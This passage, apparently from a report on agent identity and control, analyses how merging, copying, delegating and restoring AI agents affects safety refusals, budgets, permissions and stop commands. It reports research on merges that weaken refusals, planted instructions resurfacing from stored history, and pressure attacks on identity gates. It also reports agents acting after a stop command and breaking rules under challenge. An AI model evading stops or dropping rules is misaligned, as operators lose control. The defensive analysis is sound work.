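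The effect of a merge on safety also depends on the base model. Ma, Shi and colleagues built 120 merged models from three bases. Adding a mathematical skill to Qwen or Llama didn't raise the rate of harmful responses. The rate seemed to fall, but this was largely an artefact of how the judges scored copyright requests. On Mistral, which already had weak safety training, the same skill raised the rate from 48% to more than 50%. Adding a vector from a model whose refusals had been removed raised the rate on all three bases. Models that looked equally safe on a fixed list of requests also differed widely under deliberate attempts to get around their refusals, so a good result on such a list isn't enough to approve a merge.

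Ma, Shi and colleagues also tried a repair. They compared each base with a version that no longer refused, found the direction in which the weights had moved, and removed the component along that direction from the new vector before adding it. On Qwen this cut harmful responses from 46% to 18% without reducing maths performance. But when a different training method had been used to remove the donor's refusals, the repair cut harmful responses only from 47% to 45%.

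Merging can restore safety that fine-tuning has damaged. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on maths, which raised its rate of harmful responses from 11% to 28%. They then found the layers whose changes pointed away from the safety training and merged only those with the matching layers of a model trained on safe answers. The rate fell to 9%, and maths accuracy stayed at 78%. The method requires training a second model and tuning a threshold. In another test, on medical questions, the repaired model was still somewhat more harmful than the original.

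Averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning takes fewer resources, and *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that it also reduces the loss of safety. This helps because the earlier model had the safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) instead averaged models with a base that lacked that training, and their scores on a toxicity test fell. It argues that such a mix is always at least as safe as the base. But a mix of two Mistral models was worse than either parent, so a developer shouldn't rely on that claim without testing the mix.

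Roy and colleagues come closest to stating a conservation requirement for a merge. They want

A(θ_merged) ≥ ρ × A(θ_base)

where A measures alignment and ρ is a fraction such as 0.95. This names both a property and a tolerance. In practice their method only penalises a merge that falls short, so the result can still miss the target. A is also an indirect measure: it records how cleanly the model's internal activity separates safe requests from unsafe ones, which isn't the same as what the model does. Developers can therefore often keep refusals through a merge, at a cost ranging from almost nothing to a large part of the new skill, but they have to test each merged model for each property they care about. Most of these experiments used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weaker evidence about the much larger models behind many agents.

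### Two diverged histories

Suppose the landlord merges her agents' memories on Saturday. The server agent paid the plumber on Friday, and she has told only that agent not to agree to any more rent reductions. Of the three obvious ways to merge the notes, union keeps everything that either agent remembers, intersection keeps only what both remember, and selective integration keeps or drops each note individually.

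| Note | Who has it | Union | Intersection | Selective integration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promise to pay the plumber | Both | Kept | Kept | Merged into one note |
| Payment to the plumber | Server | Kept | Lost | Linked to the promise |
| Leaking roof | Laptop | Kept | Lost | Added |
| Rent of the flat | Laptop: $900; server: $1,000 | Both figures, unmarked | Lost | Both figures, marked as a conflict |
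| No more rent reductions | Server | Kept | Lost | Added |

Intersection is the worst choice here. Like an agent restored from Monday's checkpoint, the merged agent would remember the promise but not the payment, and it would also have lost a rule. Intersection does keep out a false note that appears in only one memory. A memory system called *H-Mem* (2026) uses a milder version, forming a lasting memory only from events with at least two distinct sources and leaving the rest unmerged. But agreement between copied agents is weak evidence. Both agents remember the promise because both inherited Monday's note, so if that note was wrong, the error would appear to have two independent sources.

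Plain union can also restore withdrawn instructions. If the landlord withdrew an instruction from the server agent, the laptop agent still has it, and union brings it back. *StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) avoids this by storing each withdrawal as a separate entry, which can also cancel matching notes that arrive later. It takes the union of two complete histories and then works out what the agent should see. If one branch of a project has recorded a deadline of 25 March and another 26 March, the agent sees both dates and a warning that they conflict.

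The benefit of such warnings depends on the task. On 282 questions involving conflicting facts, every method Volkov and colleagues tested scored 97.5%, including one that kept only the newest fact, because the newest fact was usually right. When they had the system decline to answer close conflicts, accuracy fell to 64.9%. But in a simulated task where the agent could check a fact before acting, keeping only the newest fact led to confident mistakes in 40% of cases, while methods that kept the conflict visible led to none. Simpler systems that also kept both values did as well as StateFuse, so the benefit came from preserving the disagreement.

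*MELD* (Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest version of selective integration. For each incoming note, the receiving agent checks whether it already has the same claim about the same thing and how similar the wording is to that of its existing notes. A language model also judges whether the incoming and existing notes agree or contradict each other. The agent then inserts the note, merges it with an existing note, links it to a related one, records a conflict, or rejects it as stale or overruled. Each decision leaves a signed record of what changed and why. MELD doesn't try to decide which side of a conflict is true.

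In a test of factual questions, memories merged this way found the needed facts about as often as a single central store, and more often than a plain union, while using about 11% less storage. The false-merge rate was low, at 1.3%, but even one false merge could matter if it combined notes about two different flats. The links also depend on the order in which notes arrive, so merging the laptop's memory into the server's may give a different result from merging the server's into the laptop's.

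None of these tests measured whether a merged agent obeys a rule that only one of its predecessors had. Accuracy is also unsettled for some designs. *GitOfThoughts* (2026), which merges agents' memories much as programmers merge versions of their code, had checked that the merging worked mechanically but had not yet compared the merged memory with the two memories placed end to end. It predicted little or no difference. *Agent Identity Fork* (2026) describes how copies also come to differ in their preferences and their relations with people. If one agent has become lenient with tenants and the other strict, neither has made a factual mistake that a merge could correct.

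### A report or the whole history

The landlord could instead ask the laptop agent for a short report and then shut it down. The server agent would read the report like any other message, so no merge would be needed. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) calls an agent that ends this way a *delegate* and its final report a *testament*. A delegate starts with only the part of the original's state that its task needs, works for a limited time, and leaves a report no longer than a limit B that is far smaller than its full history.

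Brunet treats the report and full reabsorption as two ends of one scale. As B grows, the receiver loses less of what happened but has more to reconcile with its own memories, plans and commitments. At full reabsorption, it takes in the delegate's whole state. Brunet argues that this is possible but loses information and creates conflicts, because someone has to choose between the two histories to combine them.

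These claims are conceptual. Brunet presents a framework and a research programme but no results, and the proposed experiment on how report size affects a chain of delegates hasn't been run. The nearest evidence comes from other systems. The studies of compaction found that summaries of long conversations keep the work but lose many of the restrictions, and a delegate's report could fail in the same way. Full reabsorption has a different risk, because an agent that takes in another's whole history would also take in any instructions hidden in it. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) demonstrated that an instruction hidden in a web page an agent has read can later return to its context through the stored conversation history.

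A short report with fixed headings is probably better for the landlord. The laptop agent could list all the promises it made, payments it attempted, instructions it received and jobs it left unfinished. The landlord can read a page before the server agent acts on it, but she can't read two years of notes. She should keep the full history in an archive that the server agent doesn't load, in case a tenant later disputes something the report left out.

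Brunet adds a moral caution. If a delegate really had something at stake, ending it after its report might be a wrong in itself.

### Payroll and outside email

Suppose a company has one agent that may read the payroll and another that may send email to anyone outside the company. To save money, the company replaces them with one agent that does both jobs and gives it both sets of permissions. It can now email everyone's salary to a stranger. Every permission survived the merge, and no budget grew. The company lost the separation between the two permissions:

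no agent may both read the payroll and send external email

The two predecessors had this property only as a pair, so an inspector who compared the new agent with each of them separately could check every item and still miss it. Delegation with narrowed permissions avoids this problem, because a helper cannot gain a combination of permissions that its delegator lacked.

Like the two siblings in Zhu and Wang's example, the old agents could have leaked the salaries together. But one agent would have had to send the figures to another in a message, which the company could have inspected or blocked. The merged agent already has the figures in the same context as the request to write an email.

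Security engineers call the underlying principle separation of duty. For example, a clerk who enters an invoice shouldn't also approve the payment. According to *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026), conventional access systems support this by making some roles mutually exclusive, but the permissions of autonomous agents can also combine through their interactions. If a two-person rule requires two agents to approve a payment and the company merges them, the new agent has both keys and can supply both signatures without bypassing any access control. As with copies, the payment system has to count independent approvers instead of valid keys.

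The same pattern holds for money. If the two agents had separate budgets of $1,000 and $500, the merged agent has $1,500 and the total is conserved. But a single faulty agent could lose at most $1,000 before the merge, and could lose all $1,500 after it.

One remedy is to ban the combination. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a filter that runs after other software has worked out which permissions a task needs. If those include database reading together with external email or web requests, the filter removes the permission to communicate outside. This would stop the merged agent from leaking the payroll in this way, but the agent could no longer do the email job. Under such a rule, a company that needs both jobs done should keep two agents.

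Such filters would also rule out many useful agents. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) lists ten forbidden combinations, the simplest being the power to read files together with outgoing network access. Most agents that write software have both.

A finer-grained approach is to allow both permissions but restrict where the data can go. *Scan Before You Install* argues for this with the example of an agent that could read its conversation history and send Slack messages. Having both permissions didn't mean the user had authorised it to send what it read to a recipient named in a planted instruction. Under a rule about data flow, the merged agent could email a supplier about the office lunch but could not include anything it had read in the payroll. The agent could still do both jobs, but somebody would have to label the sensitive data and track it through every summary and calculation.

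Labels on individual memories can miss information that is revealed only when the memories are combined. Suppose one agent remembers that five people in a department earned $60,000 on average in January, and another remembers that four of them earned $55,000 on average in February, after one had left. Neither average reveals anyone's salary, but an agent with both memories can work out that the person who left earned 5 × $60,000 − 4 × $55,000 = $80,000. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research, calls this kind of disclosure "composition" and finds that controls on single steps address it least.

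Merging agents' memories can leak private information even if the merged agent gets no new permissions. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a customer service agent that looks up one customer's balance and later mentions it to another. Tests that clear the agent's context between tasks can't detect this, because they erase the information that would leak. A company that merges two customer service agents has to record who may see each memory and keep that restriction attached to the memory.

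As a precaution, a merged agent should normally keep every prohibition that applied to either predecessor (the union) but start with only the permissions that both had (the intersection). It should receive any other permissions one at a time, after somebody has checked how each combines with the rest. The payroll and email agents have no permissions in common, which is a good sign that the company shouldn't merge them.

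### Debts and promises of the predecessors

If both agents worked for the same person, merging them doesn't change who is responsible for what they did. The landlord owed the plumber $600 before the merge and still owes it afterwards, unless one of the agents has paid. But the merge can leave her unable to find out whether one has. The merged agent therefore needs a new identifier with links to both predecessors, and each old act should stay recorded under the agent that performed it.

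The record matters more when the agents had different principals. Two firms sharing an office might merge their purchasing agents and then receive an invoice for forty chairs that one agent had ordered a week earlier. If the merged memory contains only "we ordered forty chairs", each firm can say that the other should pay. MELD and StateFuse both keep the origin of a claim, so an agent using either could still show whose order it was. The firms also have to agree who pays for the merged agent's new mistakes, and should do so before the merge. It would be sensible to let either firm stop it.

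Nobody can tell from an averaged weight which parent model caused a bad answer. If the merged model was made by plain task arithmetic, a developer who has kept the task vectors can subtract λ₂τ₂ to restore the model as it was without the second skill, then check whether the fault remains. Without those vectors, the developer may have only a list of the parents' names as evidence.

Holding the merged agent itself responsible is harder. On Shoemaker's account, an agent could own a predecessor's act if it inherited the plan and attitudes behind it. But merging can weaken or cancel those traits, just as averaging erased the refusal score in the toy model. If one predecessor was reckless with money and the successor is careful, punishing the successor would be hard to justify, while the firm that deployed the reckless agent would still owe the money that agent lost. Brunet asks the more practical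 question of who bears the consequences. When an operator can reset agents at will, the operator or whoever the agent harmed usually bears them.

Conflicting promises need different treatment from conflicting facts. If the two agents' notes disagree about the current rent, at most one figure is right, and someone can check the lease. But if the laptop agent promised the flat to one applicant and the server agent promised it to another, both notes are accurate. Keeping only the newer note determines what the merged agent will do next, but it doesn't release the landlord from the older promise, if that promise bound her. When two companies merge, the surviving company generally takes on the contracts of both, even if it can't perform them all. The merged agent should likewise keep a record of both promises and ask the landlord before it gives anyone the keys. She may have to compensate one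 of the applicants.

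## Tests of whether an agent has stayed the same

After merging, moving or restoring her agent, the landlord may want to test whether it is still the one she had. Researchers have published several such tests. Whether a test helps her depends on which property it measures and how the agent was changed. An agent may still give its name and catchphrase correctly after losing its ban on rent reductions, or it may sound quite different but have kept every rule.

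### Five scores

*Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) defines an agent's identity as the attributes that stay within a chosen distance of their earlier values over a chosen period. An attribute can therefore belong to the agent's identity over a day but not over a year. Perrier and Bennett propose five scores, each between 0 and 1.

| Score | How to calculate it | Change it covers |
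| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifiability | Start the agent many times from one prompt, ask who it is, and take the share of answers close to an expected description | Restarting |
| Continuity | Give the agent facts and take the share it recalls correctly later in the session | More conversation |
| Consistency | Ask each question in several wordings and take the share of pairs of answers that agree | Rewording |
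| Persistence | Compare the agent's account of its identity and goals in each session with its account in the next | New sessions |
| Recovery | Push the agent off course, correct it, and take the share of the distance it has come back | Disturbance and correction |

To test continuity, a tester might tell the agent at step 1 that its ID is 2934 and ask for the ID at step 4. If a misleading instruction moves the agent's answers a distance of 0.5 from the original ones and a correction reduces the distance to 0.1, the recovery score is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8.

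The persistence score is the average, over each pair of consecutive sessions, of

1 − d(Fₜ, Fₜ₊₁) / d_max

where Fₜ is the agent's account of itself in session t, d is the distance between two accounts, and d_max is the largest distance between any two sessions. (The full formula adds a tiny number to d_max to avoid dividing by zero.)

This formula can give an agent that has hardly changed a lower score than one that has drifted steadily. Suppose one agent alternates between two nearly identical accounts, 0.01 apart. Then d_max is also 0.01, and every step scores 1 − 0.01/0.01 = 0, the lowest possible score. Suppose another agent moves 0.1 in the same direction at each of ten steps and ends up 1.0 from where it began. Each step scores 1 − 0.1/1.0 = 0.9. A better measure would compare every session with the first and use a fixed limit.

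Perrier and Bennett tested the scores in five experiments in which GPT-4o mini played the agent, wrote its profile and graded its answers. Every score they report is 0 or 1, and identifiability was 0 in all five. They point out that this doesn't show a total lack of identity, because a looser matching rule might have given a higher score.

Their records of individual attributes are more useful than the overall scores. In one experiment, the agent's role, version and confidence threshold had moved far from the original by the sixth turn, while its directive and catchphrase were fairly stable. An operator would care about the directive and the threshold and could ignore the catchphrase, but an overall score combines all three. The scores were also a poor guide to how well an agent worked. Agents with and without a retrieved memory of the previous session both scored perfectly on persistence,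 but those without it made better plans.

None of the five scores measures whether an agent stops when told to or stays within its budget. An operator could adapt the consistency score by making one forbidden request in several wordings and counting refusals. The test would then be more like the compaction experiments, which checked directly whether agents broke a rule. The scores also apply to one agent at a time, so they can't show that four copies have quadrupled a budget.

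### What agents say about themselves

*Identity Is More Than Recall* tests an agent against a written contract, so an agent can't pass merely by being wrong in the same way every time. The contract has six parts:

I = (C, L, Q, V, O, G)

C holds core properties such as the agent's name, L its lineage and relationships, Q its mission and lasting commitments, V its values and their order of priority, and O its usual ways of working. G holds the rules for changing the contract, including who may authorise a change.

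The test installed each of 16 invented identities in agents running on each of three versions of GPT-5.6 and gave every agent 32 tasks, for a total of 1,536 responses. Each task began a new conversation, so the agent had to rely on its installed files. Some questions had opposite correct answers for two matched identities, so a sensible default answer couldn't be right for both.

The agents named the identity they descended from in all 48 cases when asked for it directly, but in only 1 of 48 when asked to describe in four sentences who they were and where they came from. Of these 48 descriptions, 14 included the agent's own name and 39 included the label of the software it ran in. In a follow-up with eight identities, the number of descriptions that included the agent's name, its parent and its collaborator's form of address rose from none to seven when the prompt explicitly asked for each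 item.

The agents had the information but usually left it out unless the question called for it. An operator who needs to trace an agent to its predecessor therefore has good reason to read the stored record instead of relying on how the agent introduces itself.

Good recall didn't guarantee matching behaviour either. On the eight fully synthetic identities, two of the models, Luna and Sol, had similar recall scores of 76% and 78%. On tasks that required them to apply their values and ways of working, Luna scored 56% and Sol scored 80%. These figures are rough, because each agent answered each task only once and another model, GPT-6 Astra, graded the answers. When Claude graded the same answers, the average score was 12.5 percentage points lower, and the two judges gave identical grades only 48% of the time. An operator who changed judges between the before and after tests could easily mistake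 the new judge's strictness for a change in the agent.

*Identity Is More Than Recall* starts separate agents on different models, with the same software and host, and acknowledges that it doesn't follow one agent through a real migration. Its results show how well an installed identity works on each model, but an operator would have to run the same tasks before and after a move to learn what the move conserved.

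An agent's wrong answer about its identity can be a useful warning of a fault. In February 2026, an always-on agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, began referring to Paul as somebody else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the problem to the software that started the agent. The software included Paul's persona in the system prompt only on the first turn of a session. The conversation history remained, so the agent could still read about Paul.

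When Fraile Navarro re-created this fault, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong in some way, compared with none of the 20 sessions in which the software supplied the persona on every turn. Contradicting the agent sometimes restored normal conversation, but rarely the persona. When asked "who am I talking to right now?", only one of the 18 agents that seemed to have recovered answered as Paul, while all 17 agents that had the persona in their prompt did.

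The text missing from the agent's prompt included its persona, instructions for scheduled checks and information about the chat channel. In another agent it could include a spending rule, so the loss can matter even to an operator who doesn't care what the agent calls itself. Asking for the agent's name is an easy way to detect such a loss, but a normal conversation doesn't prove that nothing is missing. In 20 sessions where the agent had just had a rich exchange with a person, it showed no confusion even without the persona in its prompt. These tests used one model and one kind of software, so other agents may behave differently.

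An agent's style can also drift without such a fault. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that assistants' style changes over long coding sessions and that compaction doesn't reliably reset it. Most of this drift may be harmless, but in chats without tools it also made agents break formatting requirements, which could matter if another program had to read their answers.

### The same files on a different model

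*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a move between models. The researchers gave three open models the same persona, rules, and memories of having resisted pressure, then compared how the agents behaved. The agents made multiple-choice decisions in 12 regulated fields, and a follow-up message then challenged each choice. The experiment had 5,760 runs, including variations without the persona and memories.

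Before each task, the researchers asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. All three models expressed a strong commitment to policy in every run. But after the challenge, the agent's choice complied with the rules in 93.8% of runs on GLM, 94.5% on DeepSeek and 97.1% on Gemma. A test based only on stated commitments would have passed all three models and shown no difference between them.

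Kang and colleagues set a tolerance by running each model twice with identical files. The repeats differed by less than one percentage point. They counted the differences in compliance between GLM and Gemma (3.3 points) and between DeepSeek and Gemma (2.5 points) as drift. They counted GLM and DeepSeek as preserving identity because their compliance differed by only 0.7 points.

An operator interested in control might judge these moves differently. Moving from GLM to Gemma fails the identity test even though the agent then follows the rules more often. Moving from DeepSeek to GLM passes, but the 95% interval includes a 3.5-point fall in compliance. Finding no clear difference doesn't show that a property survived. The operator should decide beforehand how large a fall is acceptable and run enough tests to rule out anything larger. Even if average compliance stays the same, the agent's behavior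 could change, since two models might break different rules equally often.

The files also affected different models differently. The persona and memories raised compliance by 5.8 points on Gemma but had no clear effect on GLM or DeepSeek. Telling the agent that its infrastructure had changed and that it should hold to its principles made no measurable difference on any model. So when the landlord copies her agent's files to a new model, she can't assume they will influence it as they did the old one. Kang and colleagues used files written for the experiment. Memories that an agent had built up with one model might transfer less well.

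### Commitments active at the same time

In that experiment, the rules were in the system prompt when the agent chose. An agent that loads its rules from stored memory may lack some of them when it chooses. In a later paper, *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, Perrier and Bennett explain how such an agent can state every commitment when asked but act without some of them. For example, the software may retrieve the budget rule when the agent is asked about the budget, but not when it is asked to pay a supplier.

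They call a commitment active at a step if it is present in a form that can affect what the model does next. They then divide the agent's activity into windows of several steps and define two scores:

P_weak = the share of windows in which each commitment is active at some step

P_strong = the share of windows in which all the commitments are active at the same step

Suppose the purchasing agent is committed to asking before it uses a new supplier (A), staying within budget (B), and keeping customer data inside the company (C). Each purchase is a window of three steps, and the agent pays at the third. The letters show which commitments are active.

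| Purchase | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (payment) | Each active at some step? | All active at one step? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | C | Yes | No |
| 2 | A, B | A, B | A, B, C | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | A, B, C | A, B | A, B | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | A | A, B | B | No | No |

P_weak is 3/4 and P_strong is 2/4. P_strong can never exceed P_weak, because commitments that are all active at the same step are each active at some step. In purchase 1, the agent pays with only the rule about customer data in view, though the other two rules were in view moments earlier.

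Purchase 3 shows that even the strong score can be too high. All three commitments were active at step 1, so the purchase counts as a success, but the rule about customer data was no longer active when the agent paid. All three were active at the moment of payment in only one of the four purchases. Perrier and Bennett say that the moment of choice matters, but their formula accepts any step in the window. An operator can fix this by using single-step windows placed where the agent makes its decisions, which makes the two scores equal.

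The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure any working agents. It shows that giving an agent a better retrieval system may raise P_weak by making each rule appear more often, but lower P_strong if long retrieved documents push a compact list of rules out of the context.

Corrective prompts may not be able to restore every commitment that has lapsed. If five have lapsed and a prompt can restore only two, the recovery score can't exceed 2/5. The other three might depend on software settings that the prompt can't change. For instance, an agent may seem to promise sincerely that it never stores personal data while its memory module keeps writing conversations to disk.

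According to the published abstract, the commitments must be active together to govern behaviour together, but being active together is not enough. The results of Kang and colleagues support this, since their agents broke rules in 3% to 6% of runs even with the rules in the prompt. A log of active rules therefore can't replace a test of what the agent does.

Perrier and Bennett developed these scores partly for debates about machine consciousness. They use two hypotheses from Bennett's earlier work. Under the first, Chord, all the ingredients of a conscious moment must be present at a single step, while under the second, Arpeggio, they can be spread across a window. If Chord is true, an agent's description of itself can be part of its conscious experience throughout a period only if P_strong is high. If Arpeggio is true, only P_weak has to be high.

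Under either hypothesis, a high score would not show that an agent was conscious. Perrier and Bennett don't claim that any agent is conscious or try to settle which theory of consciousness is right. They conclude that an agent's stable story about itself is weak evidence of a unified subject, because the agent could tell that story without its commitments ever being active together.

### Undoing a visible change

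Operators often try to return an agent to an earlier state by restoring its settings. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) explains why this may not work. It describes five layers of an agent that can change: the model's original training, its later safety and behaviour training, the text that describes the agent's character, its stored memory, and any changes to its weights while it is in use. The character text is the easiest to read and restore. The memory is also readable, but it is harder to tell how much each note affects behaviour. Changes to the weights are harder still to interpret.

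In a small experiment, Tallam gave GPT-4.1 mini a description with instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty, then replaced it with one with instructions to be concise and decisive. Under the second description, the agent received messages from users who wanted quick answers, and it could save what it learned. Tallam then restored the first description but kept the memories. GPT-4.1 graded the agent's answers to five tasks, such as what to do about an odd-looking payment request, on a scale from 1 to 7.

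| Condition | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Fit with current description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful description | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive description | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Decisive description with memories | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Careful description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Tallam measures what remained of the change with a *hysteresis ratio*:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

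A ratio of 0 would mean that the agent had fully returned to its earlier style, and a ratio of 1 that restoring the description had no effect. The ratio of 0.68 therefore means that about two-thirds of the shift towards a decisive style remained. The same calculation for thoroughness gives (7.0 − 4.0) / (7.0 − 3.8) = 0.94, so 0.68 applies only to decisiveness.

Tallam calls the evidence preliminary because it comes from one model family and five tasks. The design also doesn't rule out that an agent that kept giving quick answers was simply doing as the user asked, since one of the users' messages asked it to remember that speed mattered more to the team than completeness in a first response. Tallam would have needed another group of agents that received the same messages under the careful description to find out whether the temporary description had any lasting effect.

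Restoring the visible file didn't restore the behaviour, so an operator who wants the old behaviour back has to examine the memory as well and then test the agent. Deleting the whole memory would be crude, because it may contain preferences that users were entitled to set.

### Authorised corrections and unauthorised pressure

An agent that never changed would do very well on most tests of persistence. It would also ignore an office manager who cut its budget or told it to stop. Chakraborty, Srivastava and Nandu, in *Selective Rigidity*, avoid rewarding this by multiplying two rates:

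score = share of improper pressure resisted × share of proper corrections accepted

An agent that refuses every change scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that accepts every change scores 0 × 1 = 0.

They prove that a gate can't score more than about 1/4 if it uses only the agent's current output to decide whether to allow a change. He and Yu's argument about agents with matching states helps explain this limit. If a proper correction and improper pressure produce the same output, the gate accepts both with the same probability p. Its score is then (1 − p) × p, which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at p = 1/2.

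Chakraborty and colleagues built a gate whose decisions also depend on how the agent has been changing. They tested it on two small Qwen models in 70-turn conversations that included group pressure, false claims of authority and planted memories. It scored 0.260 (95% interval 0.212 to 0.306), and a gate that decided at random scored 0.239. The test can't clearly distinguish the two, so the proof is more convincing than the gate. The new gate accepted over 70% of proper corrections, so with a score of 0.260 it probably resisted well under half of the pressure.

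Their definition of a proper correction is also too narrow for an operator, because it covers only corrections that preserve the agent's declared identity. The landlord may want to change that identity, for instance by making a lenient agent strict. This change would be sudden and out of character for the agent, but she is entitled to make it. An attacker could change the agent in small steps that each seem in character. To tell the two apart, the gate has to check who is asking and what that person may change.

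*Identity Is More Than Recall* includes tests of whether agents accept authorised changes to their contracts, keep them in later conversations, and reject unauthorised ones. Average scores on these tests ranged from 52% to 89%, depending on the model and the set of identities. But every authorised change arrived as a system message and every unauthorised one as a user message. The paper acknowledges that an agent could therefore do well by obeying all system messages without considering authority.

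In practice, the type of message is an unreliable guide to authority. Summer Yue, the owner of the email agent, sent her orders to stop as ordinary messages from her phone, while an attacker who can edit a settings file may be able to put instructions into the system prompt. A better test would request the same change through ordinary messages and through the system prompt, with an authorised and an unauthorised sender for each. The agent, or the software around it, should make the change only when the sender is authorised.

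A looser standard may be appropriate for stop orders. Halting a purchasing agent because of a false order usually wastes a few hours of work, while ignoring a genuine one could cost the whole budget. An operator might reasonably want such an agent to stop first and check the sender's authority afterwards, but to require proof before starting again.

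## Checking one agent through all four operations

Published tests of agent identity each measure a few properties of one agent, but an operator has to check every property that matters in every agent an operation produces. We can illustrate how to do this with an invented month of results for the small firm's purchasing agent.

The office manager relies on five properties of the agent. It has a budget of $1,000 a month, of which it has spent $200. It needs her approval for any order over $100. It halts when she sends the stop command. Its records name her as its principal. In tests, it has refused to pay forged invoices.

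1. *Copying.* She starts three copies, so four agents are running.
2. *Delegation.* Agent 2 starts a helper to buy printer toner.
3. *Splitting.* Agent 2 ends, and a supplies agent and a furniture agent take over from it.
4. *Merging.* She combines those two into one agent.

| Property | What should happen to it | How to check | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval for orders over $100 | Every successor keeps it | Compare permission sets | Kept, but copies could divide a large order between them |
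| $1,000 monthly budget | The total stays the same | Keep a ledger | Wrong after copying and merging, until the manager corrected it |
| Stop command | It reaches and halts every successor | Hold a live drill | Failed: an order went out five minutes later |
| Named principal | Every action leads back to the manager | Trace actions to their source | 19 of 20 did |
| Refusal of fraud | Every successor refuses as reliably as before | Repeat behavioural trials | No forgeries paid in 27 trials, which allows a true rate of up to 10.5% |

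She can't check just one of the copies and assume the rest are fine. In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital installed new code on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) records that seven servers handled the next orders correctly, while the eighth ran old code that didn't register when an order had been filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Checking one server at random would have missed the fault seven times out of eight.

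### Permissions and approval

The manager has built the approval rule into the firm's payment service, which rejects any order over $100 without her signature, so she can check the rule by listing what each agent can do and comparing the list with its predecessor's. *DelegateGuard* (2026) applies the subset rule for delegation in this way before a helper starts, comparing purpose, data, operations and destinations. For example, an agent that may send a contract summary only to its user and to internal recipients can't create a helper that sends it to an outside web address. *DelegateGuard* also requires the helper to have fewer handovers left than its parent.

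Agent 2 may search catalogues, read the supplier list and place orders. The helper may only search catalogues and place orders, so it passes. Software can easily compare short lists like these, but other permissions need interpretation. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives the example of "read customer case 123", which is narrower than "read all support records". A program comparing only the words would miss this.

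The toner costs $110. Agent 2 approves the helper's request, but the payment service rejects the order because the manager hasn't signed it. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, similarly sends all requests for review to the human, and a parent agent can't approve its helper's requests.

Each of the four copies may place a $90 order without asking the manager, so together they could buy a $360 set of chairs. Comparing lists misses this problem because every copy has kept the rule, even though the rule now protects her less. She needs the payment service to add up related orders from all the agents, just as she needs a separate check for dangerous combinations of permissions.

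If the rule existed only in words, an agent could lose it whenever it briefed another. Suppose the rule survives each handover with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Its chance of surviving ten handovers is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

To have a 95% chance of lasting through all ten, it would have to survive each one with probability of about 0.995.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives bounds on the rule's chance of survival that don't assume handovers fail independently. At worst, each of the ten handovers loses the rule in a different 5% of cases, and the chance of survival is 0.50. At best, every handover loses it in the same 5% of cases, and the chance is 0.95. Agents that share a model tend to fail on the same cases, so the true figure is probably above the 0.60 that independence would give.

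### The ledger

Copying duplicated a settings file that showed $800 left, so the four agents together could have spent $3,200. The manager corrected this by giving each agent $200. The table shows the money left from that point on, in dollars, assuming that the agents buy nothing else that month.

| After | Available | Uncertain | Spent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | 200 + 200 + 200 + 200 = 800 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |
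| Delegation | 200 + 80 + 120 + 200 + 200 = 800 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Toner order | 200 + 90 + 200 + 200 = 690 | 0 | 310 | 1,000 |
| Splitting | 200 + 30 + 30 + 200 + 200 = 660 | 30 | 310 | 1,000 |
| Merging | 200 + 90 + 200 + 200 = 690 | 0 | 310 | 1,000 |

Agent 2 gave the helper $120 of its $200. After the manager signed, the helper bought the toner and returned the remaining $10. Agent 2 then ordered envelopes for $30 and got no reply. The ledger set that $30 aside, so the two successors divided only $60.

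Before the merge, the supplier confirmed that it had cancelled the envelopes and would take no payment. Both successors had inherited agent 2's note about the order, and each expected $30 back. Their records added up to 30 + 30 + 30 + 30 = $120 for the merged agent, but the ledger allowed $90. Zhu and Wang warn in their paper on budgets that when branches rejoin, two references to the same money must be counted only once.

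A ledger can also balance when a real payment is missing from it, so Zhu and Wang separately require that every real payment match exactly one entry. The manager can check this against the bank statement.

### The stop drill

The manager holds the drill during the toner job. Agent 1 is placing an order, agent 2 is waiting for her approval, the helper is comparing prices, and agent 4 has scheduled an order for five minutes later. All the orders go to a test account, so no money is spent. She sends the stop command and every agent reports that it has stopped, but agent 4's order still goes through at the scheduled time.

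*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) lists four things people expect of such controls. Nothing that needs approval should happen during a pause, an action that a person has rejected should never happen, resuming work should not repeat an action, and nothing further should take effect after a stop. None of the six widely used agent frameworks Khan tested fully met these expectations. In five of them, a request for approval paused one line of work while a parallel action went ahead. The fault stayed hidden in ordinary customer-service tasks because models took such actions one at a time, so a drill needs to include parallel work.

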